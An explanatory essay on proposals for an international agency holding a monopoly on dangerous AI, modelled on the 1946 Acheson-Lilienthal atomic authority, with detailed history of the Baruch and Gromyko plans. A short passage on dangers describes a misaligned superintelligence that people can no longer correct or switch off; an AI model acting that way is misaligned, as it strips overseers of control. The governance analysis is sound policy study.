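# An Atomic Development Authority for AI: a global agency with a monopoly on dangerous AI

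## What is an Atomic Development Authority, and what would one for AI be?

An Atomic Development Authority is an international agency that does the dangerous work involved in a technology and forbids anyone else to do it. The name comes from *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a US government report on atomic energy from March 1946. It proposed an agency that would conduct "all intrinsically dangerous operations" in the nuclear field and leave the safe ones to nations and their citizens, under licence and light inspection. Governments never created it. Several writers have since proposed a similar agency for AI, which would have the sole right to build or hold the most dangerous systems. One proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), describes "the world's only advanced AI facility". States, companies and people could continue to make and use other AI.

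Monopoly here means an exclusive legal right. It would be illegal for anyone, anywhere, to build a dangerous AI system outside the authority. A company that outsold all its rivals would have a monopoly in the commercial sense, but its rivals would still be free to compete.

Politicians and company heads often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but the comparison can suggest very different institutions. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for an "IAEA" for superintelligence, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and the IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants that it does not own. In September 2026 a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI regulation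 "akin to nuclear weapons", in the words of Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). That phrase could cover inspection, a treaty against the spread of the technology, or an agency on the 1946 model. In November, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two of the OpenAI founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now wanted AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards before each increase in capability. Companies would still develop AI themselves under either an inspectorate, which would check their work, or an agreement, which would limit it.

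### From reporting to monopoly

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, sorted the international bodies that AI might need into four models. The paper is three years old, but its models, with the 1946 Authority added at the end, still form a usable scale of how much power such a body could have.

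| Type of body | What it does | What others may still do | Precedent | Model in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports on the evidence | Anything | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Standard-setter | Writes rules and helps states apply them | Whatever their own governments permit | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
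| Inspectorate | Checks that others keep the rules | Build and run the technology under inspection | IAEA | The same organization, with monitoring powers |
| Joint laboratory | Does research or builds systems for its members | Build the same thing elsewhere | CERN, the European physics laboratory | AI Safety Project; Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Monopoly | Builds and holds the dangerous technology | Safe activities only | The 1946 Authority, which never existed | None |

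The scale is rough because an institution can have the power to do the work without the power to stop others from doing it, or the reverse, and an authority needs both. CERN, for example, runs particle colliders but can't stop a country from building its own, while an inspectorate restrains others but does none of the work.

At the weak end, Ho and colleagues doubted that a scientific panel for AI would have enough research to work from. The IPCC's latest assessment at the time drew on 14,000 papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison. Their Advanced AI Governance Organization takes up two rows of the table because its monitoring could be weak or strong. States might report on themselves, as under the Paris Agreement on climate. Or officials might check whether each country has adopted good rules, roughly as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering.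 The strongest version would send inspectors into large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder as the monitoring got more intrusive.

The Frontier AI Collaborative comes closest to a monopoly. It would acquire or develop cutting-edge AI and distribute it, and Ho and colleagues compared it to the 1946 Authority, as an organisation that holds and controls a powerful technology. But they designed it mainly to widen access, including for countries that cannot afford their own systems, and the design would not stop a company from building the same system. They treated control over inputs (models, computing power, data) as a separate function and gave it to the Governance Organization. A monopoly would need both functions. Ho and colleagues allowed that one institution could combine several roles, but the combinations they discussed were less far-reaching, such as a scientific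 panel that also runs safety research.

LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, puts the 1946 Authority in a different category, the enforcement of restrictions, along with bans and export controls. Each classification covers half of the design, because the Authority was meant to hold the technology, as Ho and colleagues had it, and also to keep everyone else away from it.

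Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, treat an international monopoly as a distinct arrangement. A single international body would gather the knowledge or physical resources needed to build transformative AI, meaning AI that rapidly and irreversibly changes a whole area of social or economic life. Much else, including code and data analysis, could stay outside the body, so long as nobody could finish such a system without it. They distinguish this from a strong form of inspection, in which states and companies go on developing AI but need an international agency's consent to start a large project. They also distinguish it from dominance, in which one state or company gets far enough ahead to be the only one with the technology. They think it is too soon to tell which arrangement is most feasible.

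International governance of AI has stayed weak. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found that existing international bodies worked only on building consensus and setting standards. The only controls on inputs were export restrictions on chips, imposed by individual states. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) says there is no political appetite even for an inspectorate, and notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in late 2024, does not mention an agency.

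### What the authority would have to control

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train it, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Engineers call this computing work compute and count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Much of the arithmetic can be done at the same time, so developers spread it over thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, a building full of computers with a large supply of power and cooling. Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, generally need the most compute.

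Running a finished model is much cheaper than training one, because the weights stay fixed and the computer only passes the user's input through them. In 2024 Emery‑Xu and colleagues estimated that the computing power to train many frontier systems cost around $100 million, while a single use of a model could cost as little as a few cents. Those figures have since changed, but the gap between them matters for control because it means far more people can run a dangerous model than can make one. Serving millions of users also takes a data centre, but a thief who wants to run a few copies needs much less computing power.

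AI differs from atomic energy here because a model's weights are a file that can be copied. Uranium has to be mined, and if a thief takes a kilogram, the owner's inventory is a kilogram short. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft, and each copy can be copied again. An agency that recovers stolen uranium can weigh it to find out whether any is still missing, but an agency that recovers stolen weights could never know whether other copies remain.

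Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the resulting risks as international and irreversible, partly because users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A developer can instead keep the weights private and offer access to the model over the internet. This protects the weights, but Ho and colleagues warned that outsiders may still be able to imitate a model by collecting its answers.

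*Silicon Sovereigns* argues that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons will probably be neither. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that although a trained model may be intangible software, producing one takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. Both claims can be true, because the first is mostly about having a model and the second is about making one. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that algorithms and data are easy to copy and steal, whereas advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain in which one company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the best of them. Chips are therefore the closest thing AI has to uranium, and an authority would probably start by controlling them.

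The authority's control over dangerous AI would weaken as training became cheaper. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. The estimates rest partly on image-recognition systems and may not fully apply to other kinds of AI, but even a slower fall would let many more people afford to train a model already known to be dangerous.

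Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected further differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies do much of the research, and its development is fast and hard to predict. Hatz did not dismiss the comparison, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is also a lesson.

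### The dangers, and the dispute over their size

Advocates of strict international control mostly have three dangers in mind: misaligned superintelligence, misuse and geopolitical instability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) named all three in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

A misaligned system pursues aims its makers did not intend. If people can no longer correct it or switch it off, they have lost control of it, and with a superintelligence the loss might be permanent. Misuse can happen even when a system does what its user wants, if the user wants to cause harm. Emery‑Xu and colleagues described a small drug company in North Carolina whose researchers used an AI system to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates. Some were known poisons, including the nerve agent VX, and the system predicted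 that many others would be far more toxic.

The third danger comes from competition. A state or company that fears falling behind may cut back on safety, and a state that sees a rival about to pull ahead may be more willing to go to war. People often call this an arms race. Hatz found that scholars tend to avoid the term for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a single weapon, and that some prefer "technology race".

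A monopoly would reduce some of these dangers more than others. If only one body may build the most dangerous systems, there is no lawful race to build them, and locked-up weights are harder to misuse. A monopoly makes loss of control less likely only if the single builder takes more care than competitors would have, because that builder could still create something it cannot control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy, which a monopoly would do little to prevent because ordinary, widely available AI could cause them.

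By 1946 everyone knew that atomic bombs worked, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still forecasts, and experts disagree about them. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that experts could not agree whether advanced AI might cause human extinction, and in 2025 Hatz still listed disagreement about risks as one way AI differs from nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* does find a "remarkable degree of agreement" among key states that frontier AI could pose serious national security challenges. This helps the case for a monopoly less than it might seem to, because a government can accept that AI matters greatly to its security and conclude that it had better own the best AI itself. How far along the scale people want to go depends heavily on their view of the risks. Emery‑Xu and colleagues observed that those who fear AI most want to intervene earliest,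 while it is still in development.

### Four tests for an authority

Suppose the dangers are large enough to justify trying. An authority would still have to pass four tests: feasibility, power, competence and motivation.

An authority is feasible only if it can tell dangerous activities from safe ones and keep that distinction up to date. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that in atomic energy the dividing line "is not sharp and may shift from time to time". In AI it shifts quickly. Ho and colleagues wrote that models at the frontier a year earlier were by then outdated and widely available. No agency could hold a monopoly if people could build a catastrophic system from ordinary chips and public code.

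Power is the ability to enforce the monopoly. The authority would need to find hidden projects and get them stopped, including those of the strongest states, and those states would first have to hand over control. Emery‑Xu and colleagues saw one advantage over inspection. Any large training project outside the authority would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to look closely at what each project is for, as they would if some were allowed and others forbidden. A possible drawback is a loss of national sovereignty.

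To be competent, the staff would have to understand frontier systems about as well as the best company researchers do, recognise a dangerous system in time, and protect its weights from theft. The 1946 plan relied on interesting work to attract people as good as those who had run the wartime atomic programme.

Motivation means wanting to do the job the founders set. A highly competent agency can lack it, and a devoted staff may still misread a model and release it. The 1946 Authority was to have two purposes, promoting the beneficial uses of atomic energy and maintaining security, and an agency with two purposes can come to favour one. An agency can also come to serve interests other than its founders', which would be more dangerous if its staff were competent. Emery‑Xu and colleagues worried that a group of states might capture an AI monopoly and shut the others out of its benefits, or that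 the organisation might take power for itself.

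## How was the 1946 Authority meant to work?

The five men who designed the 1946 Authority first tried to make inspection work, and turned to a monopoly only after deciding that inspection couldn't work. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his Under Secretary, Dean Acheson, to study safeguards for atomic energy. The United Nations was setting up a commission on the subject, and Acheson's committee expected the commission's other members to look to the American delegate for a plan. On 23 January the committee appointed the five men as a board of consultants to write one.

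The board's chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. Its other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. They worked almost full time for a little over seven weeks, toured the atomic plants, questioned scientists and geologists, and signed their report on 16 March. It is officially titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), but most people call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, names Oppenheimer as its main author.

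The consultants at first expected only to list several options with their strengths and weaknesses, but within a month they had agreed on one. They offered it as "a place to begin" and left the charter to international negotiation, so the design is an outline that leaves several of the hardest questions open.

### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium that engineers must separate from the common form, while reactors make plutonium from uranium. In 1946 the United States separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. A country that wanted atomic energy only for electricity would need the same ore and much the same plants.

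Most early ideas for control left those plants in national hands. Governments would promise not to build bombs, and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* objected that peaceful and military programmes follow the same course for most of the way, so a lawful plant can bring a country close to a bomb, with only the government's good faith to stop it there. Its neighbours know this, so any that suspect it have a strong reason to start secret programmes of their own. The rivalry therefore keeps producing the violations that inspectors are supposed to catch.

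Inspection also looked unmanageable. No single checkpoint between ore and weapon was reliable enough, so inspectors would have to cover every stage. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant, which separates uranium by passing it as a gas through fine barriers. Inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question staff of any rank, see industrial secrets, and track where scientists, probably including students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would hate such inspection as much as anyone. Every question from an inspector would cast doubt on the host government's word, and sooner or later somebody would threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it. The consultants also doubted that an agency that only policed could attract able people or recognise a new kind of plant.

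Nobody had ever run such an inspectorate, so all this was prediction, and the consultants did not explain where the figure of 300 came from. They rejected inspection only as the main safeguard over dangerous plants that nations ran themselves, and still called it a vital part of any system of control. They wanted to give the inspectors something easier to check.

### What the Authority would do

The consultants thought they could do this because atomic energy depended on so few materials. Uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a slightly more common metal, could also yield an explosive, but only with a substantial amount of uranium to start the process. Barnard and colleagues believed that both elements occurred in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, which limited the area to be surveyed. They wanted a system that would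 stay valid for a decade or two and could be extended to other materials later.

The Authority's first job was to own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would dig the ore, refine it, keep the stockpiles, and sell by-products such as radium and vanadium through ordinary commercial channels. Its geologists would search continuously for new deposits and have the right to return to any region as knowledge improved. They would eventually know more about uranium than any government, which would help them work out where an illegal mine might be.

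Controlling the mines looked workable in 1946, when people knew of only a few good sources of uranium, such as the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore was typically 65% uranium. According to Summerscales, it no longer looked workable by the 1950s, because uranium had turned out to be more abundant than people had believed. The consultants had expected new discoveries but thought the areas that mattered would stay limited.

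The Authority would also build and run all the separation plants and all the reactors that made plutonium, including, in time, Oak Ridge and Hanford. The consultants considered these the most dangerous operations because they produced the material for bombs. The reactors also produced a great deal of heat, but those at Hanford ran too cool to generate electricity, so one of the Authority's first research problems would be to design reactors that could. It might then hand over the electricity or steam at the plant and let the host country decide how to distribute it.

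The Authority's third function was research, including research on atomic explosives. The consultants reasoned that nobody yet knew what atomic weapons might become, that a ban on studying them would be hard to enforce, and that the agency guarding against them needed to understand them and be the first to know if some new material made a bomb possible. Nearly all other research would stay open to universities, companies and governments, and the Authority was supposed to encourage it.

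Fourth, the Authority would license safe uses. Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, it would keep ownership of all its uranium, thorium and reactor fuel and lease the fuel to national governments, which could pass it on to their own laboratories and companies. Anyone who wanted a research reactor would submit the design for approval and advice, and the lease would give the Authority's staff a right of access. The same terms would apply to reactors for making medical and industrial isotopes. Power reactors would have to wait several years while the Authority produced enough fuel for them. Their builders might have to fix iron or lead permanently into the structure, so that nobody could later replace it with uranium to make plutonium.

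The consultants hoped to limit inspection, and planned to do it systematically only for raw materials. For other activities, the Authority's engineers would learn most of what they needed while advising the operators of leased reactors and working alongside national laboratories. The Authority could also make its own operations easier to audit. It might choose a method of separating uranium because it was easier to control, or leave a deposit unmined because its output would be hard to track.

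The Authority might suspect a site it had no right to enter. The consultants suggested it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to let the inspectors in. They did not say what would happen if the country refused, and they admitted the idea raised many questions.

### Why the motive would not matter

The report's example of a uranium mine shows what the Authority would gain from owning so much. Suppose first that there is no monopoly, and any nation may mine uranium for peaceful purposes. Inspectors who find a mine learn very little, because the mine is legal and they need to know where the ore is going. They would have to follow it to the refinery and the reactor, account for the plutonium, and decide whether a discrepancy was an error or a theft. The government could insist throughout that it only wanted electricity, and by the time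 the inspectors could prove otherwise, it might be close to a bomb.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed taking away the legal right to do dangerous work so that doing it outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever the reason. If only the Authority may mine uranium, for example, inspectors who find a mine that doesn't belong to it have found a violation, and they don't need to know what the ore is for. The report called such a mine a "red light" and applied the same rule to later stages of production. If a country built its own plutonium reactor, or interfered with one of the Authority's, that too would be a danger signal, whatever explanation its government gave.

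The warning would also come early, because mining is the first step towards a bomb and a country that has just opened a mine still has to build everything else. Under a treaty that permits mining, a new mine would not be a warning sign.

Inspectors would still have to find any illegal mine. The consultants conceded that camouflage or a remote location could make a single illegal operation much harder to detect. But a secret programme would need a mine, a refinery, separation plants or reactors, and a weapons works, and they thought that a programme large enough to be a threat would be impossible to hide. This was reasonable for plants like those at Oak Ridge, which were enormous and used huge amounts of power. However, the consultants also noted that no law of nature required separation plants to be so big. If someone invented a small one, an illegal programme would be a good deal easier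 to hide.

The plan also did not settle what other countries should do after a warning. The consultants mentioned preventive action and countermeasures but specified neither. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN commission, later tried to fill this gap with sanctions that no country could veto.

### Dividing the dangerous from the safe

The consultants decided that an Authority that owned everything atomic would be hard to live under, even though a monopoly makes violations easy to recognise. It would disrupt industry, and people would come to resent and deceive it, much as they would inspectors. Such a total monopoly might also make the plan impossible to agree on.

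*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* set out a test for which activities were dangerous. Making a bomb involves three problems: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning it into a weapon. An activity was dangerous if it solved any one of these problems, either as it stood or after subtle alterations. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though a country with only a mine is far from having a bomb. Operations too small to matter for a weapon did not count.

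| Activity | Class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Safe | They contribute nothing to a bomb |
| Small reactors for research and isotopes | Safe | They hold and make too little bomb material |
| Large power reactors on "denatured" fuel | Safe, with some supervision | Diverting the fuel would be slow and conspicuous |
| Prospecting, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | They supply the raw material |
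| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | It produces uranium-235 |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Dangerous | The product can go into a bomb |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | It solves the problem of building the weapon |

The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because the fuel for a safe power reactor had to come from the Authority's plants. The consultants calculated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. If atomic power grew into a large industry, the Authority would therefore run about half of it.

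The consultants also expected the line between dangerous and safe activities to move. The charter would list the activities that were clearly dangerous and clearly safe, and set up a procedure for the doubtful ones. Some changes might need the approval of national governments, others only that of a UN organ such as the Security Council, and the Authority might decide the rest on its own. The consultants did not say who would approve which changes. This would have mattered most when an activity thought to be safe turned out to be dangerous, since by then countries might have built power stations that depended on it. They asked how the Authority could take such an activity back from nations, but left the question for later.

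### The trouble with denatured fuel

The large power reactors in the table were the borderline case, and the consultants could call them safe only because of denaturing. Denaturing plutonium or uranium-235 means mixing it with another isotope of the same element, whose atoms have the same chemistry but a different weight. Ordinary chemistry can't separate the two, so anyone who wanted the original material back would need a plant like the one at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The consultants believed the mixture would still work as reactor fuel but would not make an effective bomb by any method then known.

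A government that wanted to use a leased power reactor to make weapons would then have to shut the reactor down, clean the radioactive waste out of the fuel, remove the denaturing isotope, and build a weapons plant. The consultants estimated that making a small number of bombs this way would take about two or three years.

The Authority's control of mines and plants did not depend on denaturing, and the consultants had warned that new methods might one day make denatured material usable. Time magazine therefore exaggerated when it called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan. On 9 April, less than two weeks after *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was published, the State Department (1946) released a statement in which twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, answered questions about the report. They wrote that in some cases denaturing would only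 make a bomb much weaker. Building a plant to reverse it and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but they warned against counting on even one year without reasonable assurance that no such plant already existed.

The idea was basically sound for uranium, because uranium-235 diluted with enough common uranium can't be used in a bomb until somebody enriches it again. Plutonium was the problem. According to the US Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor Grade Plutonium*, a successful test in 1962 used reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more of the unwanted isotope plutonium-240 than weapon-grade plutonium. The yield was below 20 kilotons, and the department concluded that such material could be used to make a nuclear explosive. The government kept this secret until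 1977.

People still argue about how much the test proved. The government released few details, and *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...?* (Jones, 2013) describes the specifics as a source of controversy. If the plutonium-240 content was low, we can learn less from the test about the plutonium in ordinary power-reactor fuel. But the consultants' plan needed denatured plutonium to be practically useless without a separation plant, and after 1962 it was hard to be confident of that.

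Without that confidence, the warning time for a plutonium-fuelled power reactor shrinks. A government that seized the fuel could skip the separation plant, the hardest step, and go straight to chemical processing and weapon-building. The Authority would have had to take those reactors back or license only the ones that ran on denatured uranium. Countries would have had less atomic power of their own, and the consultants had valued these reactors because they opened the industry to national and private enterprise. A teaching presentation by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) lists nuclear power plants under the heading "on 2nd thought, not so safe". Small research reactors are less of a concern because they hold so little material, and the argument about mines does not change.

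### If a country seized the plants

In 1946 every plant that could make bomb material on a large scale was in the United States. The consultants acknowledged that other nations could either rely on American good intentions or start secret programmes. They proposed to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles over several countries, under a plan written into the charter, so that no country had an advantage over the others. They called this a strategic balance. If the plants had all been moved to one neutral country, every other country would have had to trust that country's government instead.

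The 1946 plan assumed that the Authority could not defend its own property. A United Nations guard at a plant would be little more than a token against the army of the surrounding country. Similar plants in other countries were supposed to provide the protection. If one country seized the reactors on its soil, its rivals could seize those on theirs, so the first country would gain no lead and would have revealed its intentions.

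*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed further precautions. The Authority would keep its stockpiles as small as was economically sensible, denature or dilute them where it could, and design its plants so that nobody could convert them quickly. The report estimated that, under those conditions, a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough atomic weapons to significantly affect the outcome of a war.

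They did not explain how they arrived at their estimate of a year, and there is some reason to think it was optimistic. The scientists said in their statement of 9 April that if a separation plant was already built and ready to run, significant bomb production could be only "some months" away. The plan would have put separation plants in several countries, and a host that seized one, along with a stock of denatured material, might have been in roughly that position.

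The strategic balance also protected countries by letting them arm. If it failed, an arms race would follow, with the main competitors starting as equals. The consultants thought this would relieve "the major powers" of any sense of insecurity. But a small country without a plant could only hope that a friendly power had one.

Countries would also receive the dangerous plants on strategic rather than economic grounds, even if others needed the electricity more, although each host could choose the site within its borders. The consultants suggested that countries bid for the safe power reactors, and those short of coal, oil and water power would presumably offer the most.

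### The American handover

The United States would give up its monopoly on the bomb, which the consultants expected to end within five to twenty years anyway. They divided the monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. Because shared knowledge could not be taken back, Acheson's committee outlined four stages for releasing it.

During the UN negotiations the Americans would reveal only what other delegations needed to judge whether the plan could work. The committee estimated that these disclosures might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise build atomic weapons within five years, though it doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could build them that fast. Once governments had set up the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge. It would receive industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and knowledge of how to build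 the bomb last, when it took over research on explosives. The consultants warned against too much caution, because an Authority that did not receive the information it needed might never start working.

Control of the facilities would follow a similar order. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* requires control of raw materials to come first, because nothing else would work without it. The charter might even require the Authority to certify that it controlled the world's uranium before starting certain other tasks. The Authority could set up laboratories and begin planning at once. Governments still had to negotiate a schedule for transferring or closing Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, and for dealing with the existing bombs. Once the plan was in full operation, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, the material for them, or the plants that could make that material.

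This order protected the United States if the plan collapsed halfway, because the American plants and the people who knew how to run them would still be in America. The consultants considered the timetable negotiable, and thought it would affect whether other countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan could work once they had. Acheson's committee added that the United States would eventually have to stop making bombs, but not necessarily when the Authority was founded, and that Washington would decide when. Other countries were therefore to open their uranium deposits to an international agency while the United States continued making bombs for an unspecified period.

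## Why was the 1946 plan never adopted?

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should give up what first, and by the end of 1946 neither government much wanted a deal. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for an American version of the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan next had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Even without a veto, an atomic monopoly that did not include the Soviet Union would have been close to useless.

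### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the Commission, and gave him the power to shape it. Truman wanted someone whom Congress and conservatives would accept, but soon regretted his choice, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the early atomic negotiations can teach about governing other technologies. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. On 14 June he presented a plan that kept the Authority but was tougher on violators and friendlier to business.

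Baruch's best-known change was a proposal that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China give up their Security Council vetoes in atomic cases. The veto let each of them block a Council decision, so any of them could have used it to escape punishment for building bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the consultants who designed the Authority had deliberately said nothing about the veto or about enforcement generally. Baruch promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include an atomic attack.

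He also wanted to begin with a survey of raw materials, which mostly meant finding out what the Soviet Union had. The United States would eliminate its bombs much later, once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

Finally, Baruch left more of the industry to private companies. As Zaidi and Dafoe read his plan, companies would mine and refine uranium, work the consultants had reserved for the Authority. It isn't clear how much he meant to leave to them, because the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) still lists control of uranium and thorium deposits among the functions of the Authority the United States proposed. But if private mines were lawful, a mine the Authority didn't run would no longer be a warning sign in itself.

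### The Soviet counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June with a plan to ban the bomb. Governments would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Breaking the treaty would be a "crime against humanity", but each country would set the penalties in its own law. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and monitor compliance, and the veto would apply to everything.

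National law might have been enough to punish a company or a rogue official, but the most likely violator was a government, which would probably not prosecute itself for a secret programme it had ordered.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey of raw materials | Ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Eliminated late, once no other state could build one | Destroyed within three months |
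| Plants that make bomb material | Run by the Authority | Left to national governments |
| Punishment | Swift, and fixed by the treaty | Fixed by each country's own law |
| Veto | None over punishment | Kept on all atomic matters |

### Who goes first

Both plans would have ended with no country owning atomic bombs, but the order of the steps mattered because either side might stop halfway.

Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium before the United States revealed anything comparable. If the Americans then withdrew, they would still have their bombs and would know much more about the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint in 1946. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking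 to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

Soviet leaders also had some reason to fear that a survey would help an attacker choose targets. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan.

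Gromyko's sequence exposed the United States instead, because it would have to destroy its bombs within months, before anyone could reliably check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Americans were also sending their wartime army home, while large Soviet forces remained in Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, gives this imbalance as the reason Washington would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. The Americans would still have known how to build more bombs, but they might not have had time to do so.

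A looser sequence might have helped. The State Department had drafted one in December 1945, in which a later stage could begin before an earlier one was complete. That month Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages about stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back. But even small, alternating steps would have been hard to balance. The Soviet Union's main concession was information, which it could never take back, whereas the United States could stop making bombs and later start again.

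Baruch's draft of 5 December, which survives in Russian in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946), let the Atomic Energy Commission decide when each stage was over. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes there, so it could not count on the Commission to rule that the Americans had to move on to the next stage.

Inspection would have prolonged the same problem after the handover. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their state's existence.

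### The quarrel over the veto

In public, the two delegations argued mostly about the veto. Baruch said that only would-be violators wanted one. Gromyko called such statements "light-minded", according to *1946* (Kihss, 1946), a New York Herald Tribune report on the Commission's final vote. Gromyko argued that Baruch's rule would undermine the Security Council and contradict the UN Charter. He also had a practical reason to defend the veto, since the United States and its friends had a majority in most UN bodies. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American".

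Several Americans thought the veto hardly mattered. Wallace, Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty and built bombs, the only serious sanction would be war or the threat of it, and other countries could decide on that without the Council's permission. The report that the Commission adopted in December similarly noted that a grave violation might give countries a right of self-defence under the Charter.

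I think the critics were mostly right about enforcement, but the Soviets also worried that without a veto, a hostile UN majority could formally declare their country a violator and approve a war against it.

Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch could not easily back down because he had so often told the American public that the clause was essential.

The Soviet position did soften, as Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov and then Gromyko accepted that inspectors and control bodies could take day-to-day decisions by majority vote. That narrowed the dispute over the veto to punishing violations, but the two sides still disagreed about who would go first.

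### The vote, and the years to 1949

By December Baruch was demanding a yes-or-no vote. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility, and Time's *Atomic Age* reported that only Australia and Brazil still backed his call for an immediate vote. On 20 December he accepted a Canadian compromise, and the Commission approved the plan in principle by 10 votes to 0. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for US Atomic Control Approved* (1946) recorded that Poland abstained. Gromyko refused to take part. On 30 December the Commission adopted its full report, including the ban on vetoes over punishment, again by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

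Accounts of this vote differ. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, while the Carnegie Endowment and OSTI date it to 31 December. Kihss, who reported on the vote the day it happened, states that the Atomic Energy Commission voted on 30 December. The Commission had to send its report to the Security Council by the 31st, which probably explains the confusion.

Gromyko and the majority disagreed about more than the veto over punishments, though Kihss called it "the only major item of divergence". On the same day, Gromyko repeated his demand for an early treaty banning the bomb, while the majority wanted the ban to be one part of a larger treaty on control.

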